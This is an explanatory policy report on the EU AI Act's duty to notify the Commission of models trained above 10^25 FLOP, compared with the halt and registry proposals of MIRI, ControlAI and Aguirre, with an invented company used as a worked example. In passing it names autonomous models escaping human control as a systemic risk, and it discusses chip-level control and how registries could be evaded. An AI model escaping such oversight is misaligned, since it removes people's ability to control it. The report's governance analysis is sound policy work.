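# The EU's duty to notify systemic-risk AI models, and whether it amounts to a registry of frontier training

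## What is the notification duty, and where does the 10^25 threshold come from?

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, when the computation used to train the model passes 10^25 floating-point operations, or when the company learns that it will. The company must do so without delay, and within two weeks at the latest.

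The duty is in Article 52 of the Act, a regulation that the EU adopted in June 2024 and that entered into force on 1 August of that year. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission may also designate a model as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" by its own decision, if its provider fails to notify or if it falls below the threshold but looks equally powerful. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of these models, while protecting trade secrets.

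### Training runs and FLOP

An AI model of this kind is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a set pattern. During training, a computer runs data through the model and gradually adjusts the parameters to improve its outputs. Developers usually test ideas in small experimental runs, then build the model's general abilities in one very large run on a huge body of data, called the pre-training run. They then fine-tune the model for particular uses in shorter runs. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how the Commission interprets the Act, a model's life begins when the large pre-training run begins.

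A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as a single multiplication, on the kind of number computers use for decimals. A model's "training compute" is the total number of these steps used to train it. The threshold of 10^25 is ten trillion trillion steps. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the Nvidia A100, a processor used for AI training, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, reaching the threshold would take roughly 53,000 chip-weeks, or a little over five weeks on 10,000 chips.

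The threshold is a total number of operations, which is easy to confuse with speed. Fortune (2023), reporting on the political deal behind the Act, gave it as a number of operations "per second", which would measure how fast a computer runs rather than how much computation a training run uses.

The threshold counts the arithmetic used in training, or compute, as a proxy for what a model can do, mainly because of empirical regularities known as scaling laws. As developers use more compute, a model's prediction error falls in a fairly regular way, and its abilities tend to improve. Heim and Koessler also describe practical advantages for regulators. A developer can calculate compute easily and estimate it before training starts, and an outside party such as a cloud company can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. Compute also tracks cost, so a rule based on it mostly doesn't affect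 small firms. The Commission's guidelines give a more modest reason, which is that compute combines the size of the model and the amount of training data into one number that providers can work out without much trouble.

Training compute is still a crude measure of a model's capabilities. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute each year, and improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to use a compute threshold as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, and to base safety requirements on other evidence. The Act's drafters also describe compute as only "one of the relevant approximations" for a model's capabilities, in a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the front of an EU law) reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.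 These weaknesses matter less if the aim is to know who is training very large models, because compute is then close to what a government wants to find out.

### Who and what the duty covers

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently do a wide range of different tasks and that developers can build into many other products. The model behind a chatbot, for example, can translate a letter, explain a tax form and write a spreadsheet formula, and a bank can use it in its own help desk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission looks for more than 10^23 FLOP of training, a hundredth of the compute at which the notification duty starts, and an ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. But a model trained only to transcribe speech falls outside the definition even at 10^24 FLOP, because it does one narrow task.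 The definition also excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

The provider is whoever develops such a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A Californian or Chinese company that offers its model in the EU has the same duties as a French one, and must also appoint a representative in the EU beforehand.

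Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A company that opens a free chatbot only to users in Portugal places the underlying model on the EU market that day. It could also do so by offering the model as a download or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model.

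The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Legally, the Act's references to the AI Office mean the Commission. A small firm that has built an app on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office if it cannot get the documentation the law entitles it to. The office has opened a dedicated channel for such firms, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

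### Systemic risk and the presumption

Systemic risk connects the threshold to the duty. Article 3(65) defines it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale to the businesses and people who rely on the model, and it must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025, gives as examples models that make chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and autonomous models that escape human control.

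By definition, only a model with high-impact capabilities can carry systemic risk, but a regulator cannot test a model's capabilities before its training is finished. The drafters therefore added a presumption, set out on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. A model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and so to be a model with systemic risk, unless its provider persuades the Commission otherwise.

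A fixed threshold is an awkward fit for a class defined as the "most advanced" models, since the level of capability that phrase refers to will rise over time, as the Commission accepts in its guidelines. The Act obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, and the threshold is under review, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

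Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that the Act's concept of systemic risk is too narrow. They trace the term to finance, where it means the breakdown of an entire system, as when one bank's failure brings down others. In their view, the Act wrongly locates the danger in the power of single frontier models. It can therefore miss small models embedded in critical infrastructure, or many ordinary models that fail in the same way at once, and it can cover models that use a lot of compute but that few institutions depend on. This objection is strong if the aim is to protect banks, courts and hospitals from widespread AI failure. It is much weaker if the aim is to collect information on frontier training, because singling out the models trained with the most compute is roughly the right approach for that purpose.

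### How the number got into the law

The Commission's original draft of the Act contained no specific requirements for generative AI. The law firm Morrison Foerster recounts in *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act* that Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each added rules in their later versions. The arrival of generative AI had disrupted the Act's passage, and whether to regulate the developers of the underlying models at all became one of the most heavily lobbied questions in the final negotiations of 2023, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*.

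France, Germany and Italy pressed the Spanish government, which held the Council's rotating presidency, to replace the rules on general-purpose AI models with codes of conduct. They did not get everything they wanted. The decisive session began on 6 December 2023 and ran for 22 hours before a break, by which time the negotiators had settled the rules for these models. Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. A political agreement on the whole Act followed on 8 December. It put lighter duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on those with systemic risk, and the negotiators chose 10^25 FLOP as the threshold for telling the two groups apart.

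The reason for choosing 10^25 is harder to establish. The best available account, techcom.pages.dev's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, is a garbled repost of a news report on the deal. According to it, the Commission suggested that the aim was to capture the then-current generation of frontier models, but also claimed that the negotiators had not discussed whether OpenAI's and Google's leading models, GPT-4 and Gemini, would be covered. An official added that providers would have to work out for themselves whether they were over the threshold.

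Experts told Fortune that GPT-4 was the only model that would automatically qualify. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker, in a statement dated the day after the agreement, Hacker (2023), thought the threshold would cover GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two others, and complained that it was too high. These were estimates, since OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute, but they suggest that in December 2023 the threshold was just below the compute used for the largest models. A US executive order issued weeks earlier required companies to report models above 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

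The covered group was small at first but has grown. In early 2025 the Commission referred to "a handful of companies" and estimated that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros. That July, The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) named Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and France's Mistral among the developers the rules would affect. Hacker and his co-authors now say that "many" of the language models on the market exceed the threshold.

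### When the duties apply, and what else they include

The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page gives three dates for these duties, which include the duty to notify. They have applied since 2 August 2025 to any general-purpose model placed on the market from then on. The Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Those models include GPT-4, the only one that everyone in 2023 agreed was over the threshold.

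Providers were under the duties throughout the year between the first two dates, although some press reports described it as time they had been given to comply. The Commission could not yet fine them for a breach that year, but the AI Office received information from providers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* page, the Commission can now demand information, demand access to a model to test it, order a provider to reduce a risk, restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The 2026 amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, but the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows the dates for general-purpose models unchanged.

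Providers of systemic-risk models have other duties besides notification. Under Article 55, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises, they must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including those that arise during development. They must also track serious incidents, report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and secure the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse. The duties of every general-purpose model provider apply to them too, such as keeping technical documentation, respecting copyright law and publishing a summary of the training content. Providers who release their models as open source are exempt from some of these general duties, but not if the model has systemic risk. Most of the companies concerned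 have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary code drawn up in 2025, to show compliance.

Much of this framework comes from EU product law. The Austrian regulator RTR points out that the roles of provider, importer and distributor, and the concept of placing something on the market, were already familiar from the rules on consumer goods and medical devices. An authority enforcing such rules mainly needs to know who is selling a product and whether it is safe. People who want governments to be able to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, need to know who is training the largest models, where, and with how much compute, even if the developer never plans to sell them. Does a duty written for product safety give a government the record of frontier training that it would need for a halt?

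## What would a registry have to do to support a halt?

A halt plan is a proposal for governments to stop the development of superintelligence, usually with national measures first and a treaty later. These plans usually include some official record of large training runs, but they differ on how large a run must be to matter and who should keep the record. Three plans are detailed enough to compare with the EU duty. They come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research non-profit; ControlAI, a campaign group; and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI.

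### MIRI's draft treaty

The most detailed plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full draft treaty by MIRI's Technical Governance Team. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, whose members would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. They would also ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to train older models further, because people have already downloaded many powerful models and no government could get them all back. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would be legal only with the coalition's approval.

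A new model whose compute triggers the EU's notification duty would be illegal under this treaty unless the coalition granted an exemption. The treaty's record would mostly hold much smaller training runs, down to a thousandth of the EU threshold. Like the AI Act, the treaty uses compute only as a stand-in for what a model can do. Scher and colleagues set its thresholds low partly to allow for improvements in algorithms.

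A government would have to report each of these smaller runs to the coalition's technical body before the run starts. The report must include all the training code and data, and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve the run in writing. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training, and it can order a pause if the model's abilities or behaviour look worrying.

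Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country must also hand over a register of every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that many companies use for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register must give the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they connect to each other. Countries must update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

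The limit of 16 chips follows from the limits on training. By the draft's arithmetic, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. Someone using unregistered chips could therefore complete a small run, but a banned one would take too long to be practical. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty adds that the thresholds should exclude most household and personal use, since a single H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware.

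Each government would find the chips in its own country through mandatory reporting, sales records and, if necessary, the police, while the coalition's inspectors checked that it had not overlooked or hidden any. The ban itself has to be international. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the US paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that a US–China deal without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years.

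They admit that governments don't yet have the political will for any of this, so they sketch a path that builds up in stages. In the second stage, the United States and China would tell each other in advance about training runs above an agreed threshold. They would also exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of data centres. This stage is the closest to the EU duty, and it comes before any ban on training.

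### ControlAI's licences and Aguirre's cap

ControlAI wrote its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, to find a response to the risk of extinction from AI that would solve the problem for at least 20 years. The group wants countries to coordinate their response rather than have one country impose it on the rest. The plan proposes a treaty but leaves much of the work to national regulators with some independence from politicians.

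ControlAI's short brief for governments, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, proposes regulators that would grow out of the AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several countries have set up to study and test advanced AI. A developer would need a training licence for any model above 10^25 FLOP, the same number as in the AI Act. A licence is stronger than a notification because the developer has to present its plans for reducing risk, including how it would shut the system down, and get permission.

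Cloud companies and data centres would need a separate licence to run at more than 10^17 FLOP per second, about 100 H100s. They would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. A facility running at that threshold would need about three years to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the licence would cover sites far too small to train a frontier model alone. This makes sense if developers can spread a run across several sites. Developers who build applications on a licensed model would need a third licence, so that nobody greatly improves a model after approval without the regulator knowing.

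Under ControlAI's proposal, the regulator would ban certain kinds of AI at any size, such as systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks or that improve other AI systems, rather than all training above a set compute level. This avoids outlawing large but harmless models. It also makes the regulator's job harder, because the regulator has to judge whether a system is of a banned kind, and somebody may have to build the system before anyone can tell.

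Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) relies mainly on a cap on compute, with the practical details in its *Appendixes*. The US government would begin by asking companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the EU threshold. The request would go to companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips manufactured there. The last group is smaller than it sounds, because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips. The United States could lift the pause if other countries refused to pause too.

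Within about a year, companies operating in the United States would have to register every training run they estimate will exceed 10^25 FLOP, in a database kept by a federal agency. Whoever has custody of the chips would report to the same agency how much computation the chips had performed. The agency could then compare the developer's report with the custodian's.

Aguirre also wants to build control into the chips. A cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP per second, or about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep working. According to Keep the Future Human, such a system could also change how chips behave depending on their location, or block them from connecting to chips that are not on an approved list. Later, countries with advanced chip factories would negotiate an agreement and set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA),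 which inspects nuclear sites. Chip owners would report to their own government and to the new agency, and eventually the hardware would report to the agency directly. The agency could lower the cap as algorithms improved.

The plans' numbers are easier to compare side by side. The last column converts each hardware threshold into H100s.

| Source | Ban on training above | Reports or licences for training above | Special rules for chip clusters above |
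|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100s |
| ControlAI | No fixed number | 10^25 FLOP | About 100 H100s |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 1,000 H100s |
| EU AI Act | None | 10^25 FLOP | None |

The plans' limits on training compute differ by a factor of a thousand. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would be legal under Aguirre's cap but would exceed MIRI's limit a hundredfold. But all three plans would have governments monitor hardware as well as training runs.

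### The calls to slow down

Some of the most prominent proposals of 2026 are for a slowdown rather than a halt. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) covered a report recommending a deal between all major world powers, in which the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown". Companies in several countries would keep scaling up their AI, but slowly enough that developing superintelligence took perhaps a decade instead of a year. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, asked for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation, the news agency ANI reported.

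A slowdown needs much of the same information as a halt, because neither the United States nor China can tell whether the other's companies are scaling slowly without some idea of how much compute they use. But a slowdown can survive some mistakes. If one company trains a model a few months too early, the others can adjust, whereas under a halt that one model might be what the governments had agreed to prevent.

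### A registry without a halt

People proposed registries before these plans, and for quite different reasons. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) argued that governments lacked basic information about who was training the most sophisticated models. They wanted each country to keep a registry of models with capabilities near or slightly above those of GPT-4. In the United States, a secure office in a department such as Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run it.

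Developers would have to disclose a model's size, how they trained it, what data they used and what it could do. The government would keep this confidential, and would not receive the model itself or the data files. The main sanction would be a ban on deploying an unregistered model or buying its services, so customers could ask a developer for proof of registration before signing a contract.

Hadfield and her co-authors contrasted their proposal with the draft AI Act, which would have required developers to register details of such models in a public database. The final Act is closer to their proposal, since companies file with the Commission and the public sees only a list. They also objected that the EU attached other duties to registration. They thought registration alone was enough to start with, because governments would learn how the technology was developing and could then write better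 rules.

The Carnegie registry was not designed for a halt and would support one poorly. A ban on unregistered models gives a company a strong reason to register a model before selling it, but hardly any reason to register one it keeps to itself. *AI Model Registries*, the 2024 follow-up report by McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, including Hadfield, has the same gap. It would have developers report a model before its public deployment, by which time the main training run has ended.

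### What nuclear inspectors learned about timing

Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem with late information. The IAEA checks that countries with civilian nuclear programmes don't divert material to weapons, and to do this it needs to know how each plant works before the plant starts operating. Code 3.1, a rule in the technical arrangements that go with a country's inspection agreement, sets when the country must hand over a plant's design. The original version, from the 1970s, normally required this no later than 180 days before nuclear material first arrived at the plant.

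A country could therefore spend years building an enrichment plant in secret without breaking this rule, then declare it six months before starting it, when the buildings and most of the equipment were already in place. That would leave inspectors little time to plan their checks and other governments little time to object.

The IAEA's governing board changed the rule in 1992, after the Gulf War exposed a large secret weapons programme in Iraq. Inspectors had been visiting Iraq's declared sites for years while the government worked on a bomb elsewhere. Under the modified Code 3.1, a country must tell the IAEA about a new plant as soon as it decides to build it or authorises its construction, and then provide more of the design as work goes on.

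Iran still hadn't accepted the change in 2002, when an exile group revealed that the country was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Under the old rule, Iran didn't yet have to declare the plant because no nuclear material had arrived there. Iran accepted the modified rule in 2003, then announced in 2007 that it was going back to the old one, which the IAEA says a country can't do on its own.

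The equivalent for AI would be to report a run when the company decides to train the model, rather than when the computers start or pass some number of FLOP. An enrichment plant takes years to build, and satellites can often see the construction, whereas a company that already owns a large data centre can start a new training run without building anything. That is a reason for even earlier notice than in the nuclear case. But AI companies often change their plans, and a lab might prepare ten possible runs and carry out one. Requiring a report of every plan would produce many useless filings, so a sensible trigger might be when the company sets aside chips for a particular run.

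### Five tests

These plans and precedents suggest five tests for a registry of frontier training. Such a registry is an official record of large training runs and who conducts them, kept so that a government can check or stop the runs.

1. Timing: the government learns of a run before it starts, with enough time to prevent it.
2. Coverage: the record includes every developer and every run large enough to matter, whether or not the developer plans to sell the model.
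3. Content: each entry shows who is training the model, where, with how much compute and on what hardware.
4. Verification: officials can check the entries, and search for missing ones, without relying on the developer's word.
5. Power to stop: the government can order a developer not to start a run, or to end one, and can make the order stick.

A halt needs all five. Timing matters because a trained model is much harder to control than an untrained one. Suppose a company has 10,000 H100s. On MIRI's assumptions about chip efficiency, it could reach 10^25 FLOP in about 12 days. If the company files its report two weeks after starting, the government learns about the run after that much training is done. It might still ban the company from selling the model, but staff could already be using it, and a thief could copy it. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that if a halt comes after a dangerous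 model exists, governments have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which takes far more intrusive measures.

A halt differs most from ordinary regulation on the coverage test. A food safety agency that inspects nine out of ten restaurants still makes diners much safer. But if nine out of ten AI companies stop and the tenth builds a superintelligence in a country with no register, the halt has failed completely. Experts generally credit the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states down, even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired weapons outside it or after leaving it. MIRI's team doesn't think a treaty on superintelligence could tolerate even one such exception. By the same reasoning, a registry would also have to cover military projects and models that companies keep for internal research.

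A fixed threshold also covers less over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 10^24 in two years, and a register that still began at 10^25 would miss it. Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* gives the same trend as a reason for governments to act soon. Training can be monitored today because it requires such large industrial facilities, but within a few years it may not require them.

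The Carnegie registry would be useful for policy but nearly useless for a halt. Its entries would describe the model but not the location or hardware used to train it. If a company in California rents chips from cloud providers in Texas, Norway and Malaysia, an official who knows the company's name and the size of the model doesn't know which data centre to call. Hardware details also help officials judge whether the other numbers are plausible. If a company declares a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP but has used 20,000 H100s for a month, the chips could have performed about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and officials should ask what else they were used for.

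More detailed entries would be more useful to spies, competitors, and governments that want to help their own companies. MIRI's draft would let officials see a developer's code and data but would forbid inspectors to take either off site. Even so, MIRI lists leaks of sensitive information among the risks of its plan.

A voluntary or trusting system is most likely to fail at verification. Hadfield and colleagues expected that most people who registered would mean no harm, and that a legal duty to register would help expose those who tried to evade it. That is reasonable if the authorities have another way to find evaders. A developer who wants to break a halt will not file, or will report 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure is five times higher, and a register based only on developers' own reports will look complete either way. Governments have the same problem with each other. MIRI's team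 expects that if countries declared their chips voluntarily, China would assume that the United States was hiding some, and vice versa. Each would then have a reason to restart its programme. Technical ways to check a run without the developer's help range from satellite images to devices in the chips.

Finally, a government may know everything about a run and still be unable to prevent it. If the law requires only a report, a company could report in January that it will start a run in March, on 50,000 chips at a named site. It would then have complied in full and could start in March even if a minister objected. Each of the three halt plans gives someone the means to block a run. ControlAI's regulator could refuse or withdraw a licence and delete the system. Under Aguirre's plan, the chips would eventually stop working without permission. Under MIRI's draft, the inspectors could withhold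 approval.

Stopping a run also depends on where the chips are and whether the government wants to stop it. A regulator can fine a company that sells in its market, but it can't send the police into a data centre in another country. A government that sees its own AI companies as national champions may not want to stop them, however good its records are. MIRI's draft tries to deal with both problems by letting other countries step in as a last resort, starting with sanctions and going as far as sabotage or military strikes on data centres. This is probably the hardest part of the plan for any government to accept, and the EU has nothing like it for AI.

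## What does a notification contain, and what happens after it is filed?

Suppose Larkspur, an invented company in Toronto, plans to train a language model called Wren and sell access to it in the EU. Its engineers expect Wren to need 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, counting both pre-training and fine-tuning. That is more than twice the EU threshold, so Larkspur has to notify the Commission. Wren's case shows what the Commission would learn about a large training run and how much of that anyone else could read.

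Larkspur's lawyers can work from the 2024 wording of the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that postponed the rules on high-risk systems, amends the Act in 43 numbered points. None of them alters Article 51, Article 52 or Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designating a model. The European Commission's online text of the Act marks the passages the Omnibus changed, and it marks none in Article 52.

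The Omnibus restates the Commission's power to adjust the threshold and the designation criteria through delegated acts, which let the Commission amend details of a law without a full legislative procedure. This power lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either institution can block an individual delegated act within three months, and can extend that period by another three months.

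### When Larkspur has to file

In section 2.3.2 of its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission reasons that developers should estimate the total computing power for a large run before pre-training begins, because they plan such runs and reserve the computing power in advance. If Larkspur finishes its estimate on 1 March, it has two weeks to notify, until 15 March at the latest.

This guidance was new in the final version. The Commission's working paper from earlier in 2025 had not dealt with notification in detail, according to a comparison by the law firm Orrick, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) (GPAI means general-purpose AI). The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

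If the estimate had been 8 × 10^24 FLOP, Larkspur wouldn't have to file. It would still have to track Wren's compute during training and for the rest of the model's life, because the Commission treats later training by the same company as part of the same model. If Larkspur decided a year after launch to use another 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to improve Wren, the total would reach 1.05 × 10^25, and the two weeks to file would start when the company knew this.

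Another company can also have to notify the European Commission if it modifies Wren heavily. Under the Commission's general rule, a company becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, which for Wren is about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Since Wren is already a model with systemic risk, a company that exceeded this amount would have to notify the Commission even if its own training was below 10^25 FLOP.

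### What Larkspur has to send

Larkspur must file through EU SEND, the European Commission's platform for receiving documents from general-purpose AI providers. Providers also use it to report serious incidents and to submit the safety documents the Code of Practice requires. The Commission chose it to keep the documents confidential and prevent anyone from altering them in transit.

Article 52 requires the notification to include the information "necessary to demonstrate that the relevant requirement has been met". Under the Commission's guidelines, this means Larkspur must give its compute estimate in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how it made the estimate, including any approximations. The filing could fit on a page or two.

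| Detail of the training run | Does the notification have to include it? |
|---|---|
| Provider of the model | Yes |
| Company that carries out the training, if different | No |
| Total training compute | Yes, to two significant figures |
| Method of estimating the compute | Yes |
| Type and number of chips | Only if the estimate relies on them |
| Data centre or cluster, and its location | No |
| Start and end dates | No |

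The gap in the second row exists because a provider can have someone else develop its model. If Larkspur paid a specialist firm to train Wren, Larkspur would file the notification and wouldn't have to name the firm.

The entry on chips depends on how Larkspur makes its estimate. The guidelines allow a hardware-based method, which starts from the number of chips, their speed and how long they run, and an architecture-based method, which starts from the model's design and the amount of training data. A company will probably have to mention its chips to explain a hardware-based figure, but not an architecture-based one. Larkspur can choose whichever method is more convenient, so the Commission might not learn about the hardware.

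This matters because very different training runs can have the same FLOP total. At about 10^15 operations per second per chip, 10,000 H100s would take about four weeks to perform 2.3 × 10^25 operations, while 1,000 would take about nine months. The notification would include the same total for both runs. A government would have to act almost at once to stop the four-week run, but it would have time to send letters, hold a hearing and go to court to stop the nine-month run.

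The AI Office can obtain more through another part of the Act. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation on the model's architecture, training process, training data, computing resources and energy consumption, and hand it over on request. Energy figures would help an official judge whether Larkspur's FLOP estimate was plausible. But the Commission describes this as documentation for models that companies place on the market, so it may not be ready while Wren is still in training. The Commission's description doesn't mention where the model is trained either.

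The content test is whether a notification shows who is training a model, where, with how much compute and on what hardware. The notification covers compute well and usually shows who is responsible. It need not give the location, and it shows the hardware only incidentally. If Larkspur told an official that the run hadn't begun, the official would not know where to go to check.

The notification contains so little because the Act uses it to classify models. To decide whether Wren is a systemic-risk model, the Commission needs to know that it is over the threshold, not where its developer's data centres are. The phrase "in particular" in the guidelines leaves the Commission some room to ask for other details. But the Act ties the contents to proof that the model meets the requirement, so a company could reasonably object if the Commission demanded a list of its data centres as part of the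 notification.

### Arguing that Wren is an exception

If Larkspur wants to avoid the extra duties that come with systemic risk, Article 52 lets it submit arguments with its notification to show that Wren, "exceptionally", doesn't present such a risk. Larkspur bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must be strong enough to call the presumption "manifestly" into question.

Larkspur's most natural argument is that Wren isn't among the most advanced models. The Commission compares a model with the best ones at the time of the notification, so the case for a model of Wren's size gets stronger as the leading models move further ahead. The Commission also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold, which would help a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP more than it helps Wren.

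A company can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so the guidelines allow forecasts of how it will score on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. Larkspur could train several small versions of Wren, plot their scores against the compute each used, and extend the curve to 2.3 × 10^25. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects the model's abilities, such as its number of parameters, its training data and techniques, the tools it will use and how much text it can handle at once. A company that disputes its classification may thus tell the Commission far more about its model than one that accepts it.

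These forecasts come from a company that benefits if they are low. Even an honest forecast can be wrong, since the developer may find a better way to fine-tune the model after filing. To guard against both problems, any Commission decision to accept a provider's arguments includes a duty to notify again. Suppose the Commission exempts Wren because Larkspur forecast mediocre results in mathematics and programming, and a few months later Wren matches the best models in both. Larkspur would have to tell the Commission, which could withdraw the exemption. The same applies if Larkspur learns that its original information was substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. Unless the Commission finds out some other way, it has to rely on Larkspur to report the change.

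A provider may also accept that its model is among the most advanced and argue that it still poses no systemic risk. The Commission has ruled out the most obvious argument for this, that the company's safeguards will prevent any harm. If Larkspur plans a filter that blocks questions about making pathogens, the filter counts towards its duty to reduce risks but doesn't exempt Wren from that duty. The guidelines give no example of an argument that would succeed. A company could perhaps argue that very few people in the EU will use the model, since reach is part of the Act's definition of systemic risk. But the definition also covers foreseeable harm to public safety, which a model with few users can cause.

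Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send Larkspur a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file, while protecting other companies' secrets. The final decision must include reasons.

Larkspur's duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission rejects them, the duties count from the moment Wren met the condition for systemic risk, so Larkspur can't gain time by filing a weak case. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end on the day it informs Larkspur. This is hard on a company that turns out to be right, which will have paid for months of compliance it didn't need. But suspending the duties during the review would be harder to defend, because any company could then put off its safety duties just by submitting arguments.

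The exemption procedure leaves the Commission's own record mostly intact, because Larkspur has to notify the Commission about Wren before it can get an exemption. The public list covers only models with systemic risk, so an exempted Wren would presumably not appear on it. A government planning a halt would want the Commission's fuller record, including exempted models, because several years of better algorithms and further training could make one of them dangerous.

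### When the Commission designates a model itself

If Larkspur never files, the Commission can designate Wren under Article 52(1) once it finds out about the model. According to *Recital 113*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, this power covers both models the Commission hadn't known about and models whose providers failed to notify it. Larkspur's duties would again date from when Wren met the condition, and the Commission could fine the company for not notifying.

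The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, under Article 52(4). Suppose Larkspur trains a smaller model, Sparrow, with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and it turns out to be unusually good at operating other software without supervision. The Commission could designate Sparrow only if it found that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It could act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that supports the AI Office. Larkspur's duties would start only when the Commission informed it of the decision.

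As adopted in 2024, Annex XIII has seven criteria for this judgement:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or substitutes for it such as the cost, duration or energy use of the training
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including its autonomy, its scalability and the tools it can use
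- its reach in the EU market
- its number of registered end-users

A model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. The European Commission adds, in its answers to questions about AI agents (AI systems that take actions as well as produce text), that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Sparrow could therefore qualify as a systemic-risk model because of what it can do or how many business users it has.

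CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, a law firm's commentary on Anthropic's Mythos model, concludes that the Commission can seemingly designate a model it hasn't evaluated. At the time, it was unclear whether the AI Office had been able to examine Mythos. Designating models without access would make it harder for companies to avoid the duties by keeping officials away, but a company could complain that the decision relied on press reports and published test scores.

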